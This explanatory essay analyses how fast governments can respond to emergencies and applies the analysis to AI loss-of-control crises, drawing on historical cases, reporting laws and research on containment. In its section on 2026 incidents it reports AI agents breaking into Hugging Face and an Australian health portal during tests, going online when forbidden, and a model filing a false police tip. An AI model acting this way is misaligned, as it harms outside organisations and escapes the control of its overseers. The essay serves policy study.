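# How Fast Governments Can Act in an Emergency, and What That Implies for an AI Crisis

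## What counts as government reaction time

Governments usually take months or years to change what people and companies do, but in some emergencies they have done so within days or even hours. Those emergencies are relevant to AI policy because they help show how quickly a government could realistically respond if an AI system began to cause serious harm.

The harm might come from people who misuse an AI system or from loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

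Reaction time, as the term is used here, runs from the start of a harmful event to the moment when a government measure takes effect on it. It is the sum of four stages:

- Detection ends when someone able to alert the government notices the event.
- Decision ends when the responsible officials choose a measure.
- Authorization ends when the chosen measure has legal force.
- Implementation ends when the measure has changed what happens in the world.

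Economists have long divided policy delays in a similar way. Milton Friedman's *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) separates the time from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. In emergencies, it is useful to split the middle lag into decision and authorization, because officials may agree on a measure in one meeting and then find that no law lets them take it.

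Work on AI incidents tends to list verification, or checking that an event is real and is what it appears to be, as a separate step. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists detection, verification, response and recovery. In the four-stage scheme used here, verification is part of decision and could easily take up most of that stage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they needed to know who was attacking before they could choose.

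Reaction time ends when a measure takes effect, even if the danger has not passed, so it does not include recovery. Gruetzemacher points out that containing an AI system does not get rid of it, and that lifting the containment too early brings back the original danger. A government could therefore react in an afternoon and still face the crisis for months.

### Overlaps and starting points

The stages can overlap. Lawyers can draft an order while officials are still arguing about whether to issue it. To avoid counting the same hours twice, each stage must include only the time after the previous stage ends. If a draft takes four hours and the lawyers start three hours before the decision, authorization adds one hour to the total.

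Deciding when to start the clock is harder. The Slammer worm of 2003 was a self-copying program that attacked Microsoft database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) put its first infections slightly before 05:30 UTC on January 25 and found that many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour. But researchers had discovered the flaw it exploited in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a repair before the worm spread. The response took about an hour if counted from the start of the harm, but six months if counted from the first warning.

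Public health agencies have had to settle what counts as reaction time to grade themselves. Their 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the early response. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* traces the target to a 2021 proposal by Frieden and colleagues. The first seven days run from the "date of emergence", which depends on the disease. According to *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, a study of a Ugandan border post, the clock for a disease new to an area starts when the first known patient develops symptoms. For a disease that is always present, it starts only when cases rise above the usual level by a preset amount. Health workers may therefore have been treating patients with a familiar disease for some time before the clock starts.

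Measuring reaction time from official recognition leaves out the time spent on detection, which can make a slow response look fast. In West Africa, health workers misdiagnosed the Ebola outbreak of 2013 for months, and a count that began with the correct diagnosis would miss those months. Friedman noted that the recognition lag could even be negative if someone forecast the trouble accurately, though he thought economic forecasters' record gave little reason to hope for that.

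The start of harm is the fairest default starting point for measuring reaction time, because that is when delay begins to hurt people. Investigators can often establish when harm began only afterwards, and for some events they never can. A figure for reaction time means little without a stated starting point.

### Which stage to shorten

Suppose, for example, that an AI agent escapes its operator's control and starts breaking into company networks. A security firm notices after 30 hours and calls the government. Officials take 6 hours to decide to order cloud companies to cut off the computers the agent is running on. The order takes 2 hours to become legally binding, and the companies take 4 hours to comply. The reaction time is 30 + 6 + 2 + 4 = 42 hours.

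The table shows the effect of halving the length of each stage separately. The last column is based on the assumption that the harm starts at 1, doubles every 6 hours until the order takes effect, and then stops.

| Change | Reaction time | Harm when the order takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 hours | 128 |
| Detection halved to 15 hours | 27 hours | 23 |
| Decision halved to 3 hours | 39 hours | 91 |
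| Authorization halved to 1 hour | 41 hours | 114 |
| Implementation halved to 2 hours | 40 hours | 102 |

Only faster detection shortens the total much. It saves 15 hours, more than the government would save if decision, authorization and implementation all took no time. A new emergency statute that halved authorization time would save one hour out of 42. These numbers are invented, and a different stage could be the longest in a real case, which is the reason to time each stage separately.

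The example also makes the doubtful assumption that one stage can shrink without affecting the others. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Slow detection would then also lengthen implementation or make it impossible. Choosing a different measure can also shift delay from one stage to another. Friedman suspected that the economic measures governments can take soonest are roughly the ones that take longest to work, although he called his analysis "highly conjectural".

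### The cost of delay when harm doubles

If harm doubles at a fixed interval T, its size after a time t is

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/T)

A delay of length d then multiplies the final harm by 2^(d/T), and acting earlier by d avoids a fraction 1 − 2^(−d/T) of it. In the invented case T is 6 hours, so a 6-hour delay doubles the harm from 128 to 256. Those 6 hours add as much harm as the previous 42. A full-day delay allows four doublings, which takes the harm from 128 to 2,048.

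A six-hour delay does the same harm whether it happens because nobody read an alert or because an order was waiting for a signature. Small time savings also reduce harm more than proportionally. Taking 3 hours off the decision shortens the reaction time by 7 percent but cuts the harm by 29 percent.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* does a version of this calculation for England, where the first mandatory lockdown began on March 23, 2020. In its simulations, acting one week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74 percent by June 1, and acting two weeks earlier would have cut them by 93 percent. The formula gives almost the same result. If acting one week earlier leaves 26 percent of the cases, acting two weeks earlier should leave 26 percent of 26 percent, or about 7 percent. These figures imply a doubling time of around 3.6 days. The match with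 the formula may only reflect the simulation's assumptions.

A second model fits steady doubling less neatly. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* put deaths in England's first wave at 48,600. It estimated 25,600 deaths for a lockdown one week earlier and 132,800 for one a week later. Steady doubling would give the same factor in both directions, but these factors are 1.9 and 2.7. The ranges are wide, though (15,900 to 38,400 deaths for the earlier date and 91,900 to 180,700 for the later one), and a single factor of about 2.2 per week would fit both. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that an earlier lockdown would have meant approximately 23,000 fewer deaths. That is the difference between 48,600 and 25,600, so it is probably not a separate estimate.

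Delay can also make the eventual measure harsher. In the simulations in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, starting a week earlier shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thinks earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

### Sudden failures

Doubling always stops eventually. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a computer worm runs out of vulnerable machines. After that, further delay does little additional harm, because most of the damage has already been done.

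A failure counts as sudden for a given government if it does its damage in less than that government's reaction time. The same failure can therefore be sudden for one government and not for another.

The Slammer worm is the clearest real case, although the people who responded were mostly network operators, not officials. In its first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm slowed down after about three minutes because it was clogging the networks it travelled on, but it still reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines and caused cancelled flights and cash machine failures. The filters that went up within the hour relieved the congestion, but according to Moore and colleagues they did nothing to limit the spread. A response within 30 minutes would also have come too late to limit it.

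The Code Red worm of 2001 doubled about every 37 minutes. At that pace, it would have taken about 11 hours to spread from one machine to the 359,000 it eventually infected. Operators who can react in an hour would have had time to act while Code Red was spreading, though not Slammer. A government that needs 42 hours would have been too late for either worm.

Some writers expect AI failures to look more like Slammer. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* contrasts industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI malfunctions that could spread through connected networks in minutes. This is a prediction about future systems, and other worrying scenarios are slower. In Gruetzemacher's "slow capture" scenario, people lose control over years as they come to depend on AI and forget how to manage without it. Forecasts about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning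 AI far more capable than people, vary even more. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives minutes to days for a fast transition from human-level AI, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. A four-month transition would leave time for an emergency order, but perhaps not for a new law.

A sudden failure may not last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, some shares fell to one cent and recovered within minutes, partly because of automated trading. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, use the term "persistence" for how hard a failure is to interrupt, separately from its speed. A failure that is both sudden and persistent would be the worst case for a government, because the damage would be done before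 any order took effect and would then be hard to undo.

### The fastest cases as a lower bound

Ordinary policymaking is a poor guide to how fast a government can move. OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy*, a textbook chapter, says that new spending or tax cuts to fight a recession can take many months, or more than a year, to begin. Legislators debate, committees hold hearings, and funding often has to wait for the next budget. Emergencies remove many of these delays, so they better show how fast a government can act.

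The shortest reaction time on record for a given kind of measure can serve as a best case, but not as a forecast. Reaction times vary greatly between kinds of measures. Closing US airspace on September 11, 2001 took hours, while Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines, took months to deliver its first doses.

The fastest comparable response on record is only a rough lower bound on government reaction time, since another government might act faster. It may also make governments seem faster than they usually are, because people remember and study the fast cases. The bound therefore works best as a one-sided test. If a failure would finish its damage sooner than the fastest comparable response, nobody should count on a government with similar preparation to stop it. If the failure would take longer, the government has a chance of stopping it but may still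 be too slow.

Many of the fast cases also relied on powers and plans that already existed, so a reaction time of a few hours may leave out years spent writing a statute. A government facing a new kind of threat without such preparation could be much slower than past cases suggest. Chatham House, a London policy institute, expects that improvising everything in an AI crisis would take too long. It recommends drafting measures for particular situations beforehand, though it accepts that using them would still depend on political will at the time.

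By the same reasoning, a better-prepared government could act faster than governments have in the past. Staffing is one obvious place to start. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) reports that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis and typically takes months to hire. But preparation shortens some stages more than others. Friedman observed that settling tax changes in advance would remove the delay in deciding on them, but officials would still have to inform taxpayers and circulate new forms.

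Governments can save the most time by authorizing a response in advance and having it trigger automatically. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall steeply, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when they exceed safety limits. Gruetzemacher proposes similar circuit breakers for AI accidents and thinks governments could introduce them now with fairly little political difficulty. He would generally not use them for the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power grids, because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe. For those measures he wants very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level, both of which take time.

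## How officials come to see that there is a crisis

Someone often notices a crisis well before any official treats it as one. At 7:02 a.m. on December 7, 1941, two US Army radar operators in Hawaii picked up a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. They telephoned the information center, where the lieutenant on duty assumed the aircraft were American bombers due from California and told the operators not to worry. Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor less than an hour later.

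The detection stage ends when officials notice the event. In the decision stage, they must first accept that it is an emergency, and this can take longer than everything that follows.

### Signals and noise

The best-known study of this gap is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). The United States had broken Japan's main diplomatic cipher by 1941. In one decoded message from that September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into zones and report which ships lay in each. Wohlstetter called evidence like this a signal, and the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it noise. Japanese agents were reporting on ships in other ports too, and much of the intelligence pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia. That intelligence was correct, since Japan attacked Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor, but it drew attention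 away from Hawaii.

Wohlstetter concluded that the government had plenty of relevant evidence before the attack on Pearl Harbor, but that it became easy to tell from the noise only afterward. Few officials could see the decoded messages, and nobody was responsible for combining all the evidence. Past false alarms also slowed reactions. About an hour before the bombing, a destroyer reported attacking a submarine near the harbor entrance, but commanders waited for confirmation because earlier submarine reports had been wrong.

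The historian David Kahn later disputed Wohlstetter's account. He argued that the main problem was missing intelligence, because no decoded message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. His view implies that governments need to collect more evidence, whereas Wohlstetter's implies that they need better ways to sort the evidence they have.

AI companies have run into both problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it left out some relevant transcripts, which staff found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same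 four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts, and nothing else as serious.

### Focusing events

A sudden, visible harm can get officials' attention even when they have a lot of other information to sort through. Political scientists call such a harm a focusing event if it puts a problem at the top of the government's agenda.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people working on health and transportation policy in Washington, explains why such events sometimes lead to new policy. Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently: the problems people are worried about, the solutions that specialists have developed, and the political mood. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. A disaster can draw officials' attention to a problem, but they rarely have time to invent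 a solution while the window is open, so they tend to adopt one that somebody has already prepared.

Thomas Birkland tested part of this idea in *After Disaster* (1997), which covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or a sign of possible greater harm), with the harm concentrated in one place or group. Officials and the public also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland measured attention through news coverage and testimony to Congress, and looked at what the witnesses talked about.

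Attention generally rose after disasters, but its effect depended on who was ready to use it. After earthquakes, an organized community of scientists and engineers pressed for measures to reduce future damage. Hurricanes had no comparable community, and discussion after them focused more on relief for the places they had hit. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, Congress passed an oil spill law that had been stuck for over a decade. The president signed it in August 1990, about 17 months after the spill.

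Some disasters change policy very little. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and 6 adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a proposal to expand background checks for gun buyers won 54 votes in the US Senate, 6 short of the 60 it needed. In Australia, federal and state ministers agreed on strict national gun controls 12 days after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. Both events were sudden, horrifying and known to everyone at once, so Birkland's definition does not distinguish between them. Kingdon would attribute the difference to the political stream, because a minority of US senators could block the proposal. That explanation is plausible, but such differences are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

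The theory is also mainly about new policy. A focusing event may lead to better powers for officials in the next crisis, but usually only after the harm that drew their attention has happened. To act during a crisis, officials have to make decisions with incomplete evidence.

### The recognition threshold

The recognition threshold is the strength of evidence at which officials treat a situation as an emergency. A simple decision rule shows where it ought to be. Let p be the probability that the crisis is real, B the net benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is a false alarm. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of acting is then

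pB − (1 − p)C

which is positive when

p > C/(B + C)

Suppose an AI agent may be spreading through company networks, and stopping it now would prevent $10 billion of damage. Taking one AI model offline would cost $0.5 billion whether or not the alarm is true. Officials should do so if the chance that the alarm is true is above 0.5/10, or 5 percent, even if the alarm is probably false. If the only measure that works is to shut down a large part of the country's cloud computing, at a cost of $5 billion, the threshold rises to 50 percent. At a cost of $9 billion, it is 90 percent.

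Higher thresholds take longer to reach. Suppose officials initially put the chance that the crisis is real at 1 in 1,000. Strong evidence doubles the odds every hour, while weak evidence raises them by 20 percent an hour. The table shows how many full hours pass before the probability exceeds the threshold.

| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Wait with strong evidence | Wait with weak evidence |
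|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 5% | 6 hours | 22 hours |
| $5 billion | 50% | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| $9 billion | 90% | 14 hours | 50 hours |

Choosing the most expensive measure instead of the cheapest adds a delay of 8 hours when the evidence is strong and 28 hours when it is weak. If harm doubles every 6 hours, it grows by a factor of about 2.5 in 8 hours and about 25 in 28 hours. Slow-building crises tend to produce weak evidence, as with the early COVID-19 warnings, so an expensive measure can come very late even if every official follows the rule.

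Waiting can also raise the threshold, because a measure cannot prevent damage that has already happened. Once half of the $10 billion is lost, the $5 billion measure costs as much as it could save, so no amount of evidence would justify it.

The rule is too simple because it compares acting now only with never acting. If officials can learn a lot in the next hour and the harm is growing slowly, they may do better to wait even when p is above the threshold. A small, reversible measure, such as pausing one model while investigators look into the alarm, can be better than either waiting or taking the drastic step.

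Officials may also give more weight to false alarms than society does. In 1976, after a small swine flu outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Some of them developed a rare nerve disorder, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control, who had recommended the program, lost his job the next year. An official who remembers such cases may fear a false alarm more than a late response. For the $0.5 billion measure, giving the cost of a false alarm five times as much weight raises the threshold from 5 percent to about 21 percent.

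For AI, officials may not even agree on which event p is the probability of. Stix and colleagues found no common definition of loss of control, and warn that this could lead people both to raise false alarms and to miss early signs. They propose three degrees, the mildest of which is a "deviation", which causes some harm but less than the economic losses that US agencies use to define a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. The incidents that became public in 2026 look like deviations.

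### How long the AI incidents of 2026 took to surface

In the most serious of these incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, traces the earliest related behavior to May 8. An OpenAI team saw some of it that month, including agents using the internet when they were not allowed to.

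On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff investigated and decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the affected internal service offline on July 4, after the service had failed, and resumed testing on July 7. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed. OpenAI later commissioned an outside review and limited it to July 7 to 13, when many of the key events took place, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

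Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and announced the attack on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI's staff found the activity in their own systems on July 19. The next day they connected it to Hugging Face and contacted the company about its stolen credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). By July 23 the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*).

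OpenAI's public statement came 74 days after the earliest related behavior and 24 days after the alert. The handling of the alert is the better example of a recognition failure. Pausing one test would have caused little disruption, so even a small chance of a real problem would have justified it. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though it had the hindsight that Wohlstetter warned about. Under its new procedure, monitoring must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the work pauses automatically if nobody resolves the problem.

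The Australian case took longer. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the case using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10.

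The email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found it about 36 hours later, began checking its claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. The breach was public by September 24, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

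The third incident was minor. Late on July 18, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The department's system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28 and on October 7 told the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic also informed the White House. On October 9 it published the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covers other unintended actions on government websites.

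| Incident | Began | Developer identified it | Affected organization knew | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | After July 7 | July 19 | By July 16 | July 16 (OpenAI's role: July 21) |
| Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 11 | By September 24 |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

In the last two cases, the developer took up to 54 and 72 days to notice what its model had done. It then took 29 days or more to email the Australian agency and 9 days to tell the Philadelphia police. The four-stage scheme counts the delay between noticing and notifying as decision time, so officials can lose weeks of it before they know there is anything to decide.

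Hugging Face learned of its intrusion fastest because it was monitoring its own systems. Whether the public learns of an incident can also depend on outsiders. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May, and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Google disclosed this only after a newspaper asked about it.

These lags may be a poor guide to a severe crisis. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, whereas an AI system that shut down hospitals would attract attention within minutes. But lags can be measured only for incidents that somebody eventually found, and any that remain hidden would make the true average longer.

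The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest to Birkland's idea of a focusing event, because most officials learned of it when the public did. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the disclosure. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more information, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. OpenAI asked California to strengthen an AI safety law that the company had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

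### Reporting deadlines

That law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (text published by Counsel Stack). The law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks (CalMatters, 2025).

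California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake.

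New York's RAISE Act defines an incident in much the same way as California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting it. Developers will have 72 hours after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is similar to California's. The act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so it applied to none of the 2026 incidents. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

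Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can choose to follow to comply with the act, sets deadlines that run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Developers have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The 5-day category is the closest match for the Hugging Face intrusion. But it is debatable whether the duty to report applied, because an internal research model was mainly responsible for the intrusion and the act is aimed at models that companies put on the EU market.

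If these deadlines had covered all three incidents, OpenAI would have missed even a 15-day limit for the Medicare breach. It knew about the breach by August 12, so that limit would have expired two weeks before it emailed the agency. Anthropic took 9 days to tell the Philadelphia police, which would have met a 15-day limit but not one of 5 days or 72 hours. Whether OpenAI would have met the deadlines for the Hugging Face incident depends on what counts as discovery, because it went public 2 days after July 19 but 24 days after the June 27 alert.

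In the Philadelphia case, 72 of the 81 days passed before discovery, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that time. A legal duty to monitor models would address that delay more directly. Even a report filed on time might not reach the right officials. SB 53 allows California's emergency office and attorney general to pass incident reports to the governor or the federal government, but does not require them to.

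## When the power existed and was not used in time

Officials sometimes have both a warning and the legal power to act on it, and still wait. Most of the delay in such cases falls in the decision stage, so these cases can help show what slows decisions down. The table covers four American cases, two of which involved two separate decisions. It measures each delay from a warning the government had already received, so it leaves out any earlier harm.

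| Decision | Warning | Measure | Who could order it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash | Internal risk estimate, December 11, 2018 | Grounding, March 13, 2019 | Head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 92 days |
| Ground it after its second crash | Crash, March 10, 2019 | Grounding, March 13, 2019 | Head of the FAA | 3.5 days |
| Send a large active-duty force after Hurricane Katrina | Federal emergency declaration, August 27, 2005 | Troop order, September 3, 2005 | President | 7 days |
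| Let other laboratories use their own COVID-19 tests | Reports of faulty government kits, February 8, 2020 | New policy, February 29, 2020 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 21 days |
| Inspect an infant formula plant after a complaint | Whistleblower's complaint, October 21, 2021 | Inspection, January 31, 2022 | FDA | 102 days |
| Mobilize formula supplies | Recall, February 17, 2022 | Emergency order, May 18, 2022 | President | 90 days |

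### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had activated MCAS, flight software that pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

The FAA could have grounded the model that week. Once its head determines that an air safety emergency exists, the agency can issue an order that takes effect immediately. The FAA eventually used that power to ground the plane in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019).

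Instead, on November 7, the agency issued a directive telling pilots to treat the problem as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already trained for. The directive did not mention MCAS, and most MAX pilots first heard of the software from a Boeing message three days later. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a software repair the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, even with the directive in force. A review board in the agency's Seattle office saw the estimate on December 11. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on the repair, and the company delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

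The second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people. Regulators then moved at very different speeds:

- **March 10, 8:44 a.m. in Ethiopia:** Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes.
- **March 11, 9:00 a.m. in Beijing (19 hours later):** China's regulator orders its airlines to stop flying the model, as AP's *China orders MAX 8 planes grounded after Ethiopia crash* (2019) reported. They had until 6 p.m. to comply, according to Quartz's *China is the first country to ground the Boeing 737 Max*.
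- **March 11:** The FAA tells other countries that it has no data to justify any action.
- **March 12, 6:10 p.m. in Washington:** The FAA repeats that it sees "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Britain, France, Germany, Australia and others have already grounded it.
- **March 13, 3:00 p.m. in Washington (85 hours after the crash):** The FAA grounds the plane.

Some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the 737 MAX sooner. On March 12, one of them estimated in a draft analysis that the risk was over 13 times the agency's guideline. An official said at the time that this suggested a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* (Shepardson, 2023). The engineer never finished the analysis, and managers never reviewed it, because detailed flight data were missing.

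Two official inquiries explain the delay differently. In the House committee's report, its Democratic staff blamed the delay on the FAA having grown too close to Boeing. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA usually waited for detailed data, but called the underlying processes "outdated", according to Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*. Both explanations could be true, since an agency that always waits for detailed data will often be waiting for the manufacturer to supply it.

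### Hurricane Katrina

President George W. Bush declared a federal emergency on Saturday, August 27, 2005, two days before Katrina struck the Gulf Coast. Forecasters were predicting that a Category 4 or 5 hurricane would hit New Orleans. The national plan left further steps to the secretary of homeland security, Michael Chertoff, so the declaration alone did not start the full federal response.

The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* says that Chertoff should have taken four steps that Saturday: designated the storm an Incident of National Significance, convened a group of senior officials to plan for it, named someone to lead the federal effort, and invoked the plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex. Chertoff made the designation on August 30, the day after landfall, and never invoked the annex, under which agencies send help before states ask for it. The *Los Angeles Times*'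 *Scathing Katrina Report* notes that he travelled to Atlanta for a conference on bird flu while people in New Orleans were stranded on rooftops.

The delay also shows in the troop numbers. The National Guard, which governors control, had 7,522 people in the disaster area on the day of landfall and 11,003 two days later. Active-duty forces, which the president controls, numbered 1,000 on August 30 and 4,631 on September 3. That day Bush ordered in more than 7,000 additional soldiers and marines, and the active-duty total reached 10,952 on September 4. Active-duty forces therefore took about four days longer than the Guard to put 11,000 people in the area.

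Part of the delay came from how states had to ask for help. A request for active-duty troops went from the state to a FEMA coordinator, then to a military coordinator, the joint task force, Northern Command, the office of the defense secretary and the Joint Staff. Officials checked it at each step. At one point the Defense Department was writing its own requests and sending them to FEMA, which copied them and sent them back, according to testimony quoted by the House Select Committee.

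Bush and Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, also spent time discussing who would command the troops. Bush proposed that one general lead both the federal troops and the Louisiana Guard, answering to Blanco for the Guard. She declined on September 3. The active-duty troops did not need that agreement to deploy, and they came without it.

Invoking the annex might not have helped as much as the committee's criticism of Chertoff suggests. The committee found that the annex as written would have delayed the active-duty response, because it did not make clear whether federal agencies should still leave the first 48 to 72 hours to local responders. The White House also found fault with the wider system, and its review proposed letting the federal government take over the entire operation in "extraordinary circumstances" (The Washington Times, 2006).

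### COVID-19 tests

In February 2020, the US government's emergency powers briefly made it harder to test for COVID-19. Many American hospital laboratories normally design some of their own tests without asking the FDA. On February 4, the health secretary declared that the emergency justified authorizing COVID-19 tests under special rules that allow faster approval, and the FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day. But the FDA also expected laboratories to get this approval before using their own tests.

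The CDC began shipping kits to state and local laboratories that week. By February 8, some had reported that the kits gave a positive signal on samples containing no virus. The CDC acknowledged the problem publicly on February 12, and most public laboratories had to keep sending samples to the CDC in Atlanta. On February 24, their national association asked the FDA to let them use their own tests. Two days later, officials told laboratories that they could use the CDC kit without its faulty third component. On February 29, the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their own tests after validating them, and apply for authorization afterward.

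That last step needed no new law. The FDA said it would temporarily stop enforcing its requirement, and it could have said so on February 8. The English lockdown simulations imply a doubling time of about 3.6 days. At that rate, an undetected outbreak would grow almost 60-fold in the 21 days from then until the FDA acted. Nobody knows how much of that growth wider testing would have prevented.

The health department's inspector general later traced the faulty kits to weak quality controls at the CDC. But the country went three weeks without an alternative because the FDA had expected the CDC's test to be enough at first, as in earlier outbreaks, and had no substitute ready when it failed.

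### Infant formula

In September 2021, the FDA learned that a baby had fallen ill with Cronobacter, a bacterium that can kill infants, after drinking formula from an Abbott plant in Sturgis, Michigan. The plant made a large share of American infant formula. On October 21, the agency received a 34-page complaint from a former employee of the plant, alleging falsified records and poor cleaning practices.

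The FDA could inspect the plant whenever it chose. Its staff interviewed the whistleblower on December 22 and planned an inspection for early January, but a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant delayed it until January 31. Inspectors found Cronobacter in the building. Abbott recalled several products on February 17 and stopped production.

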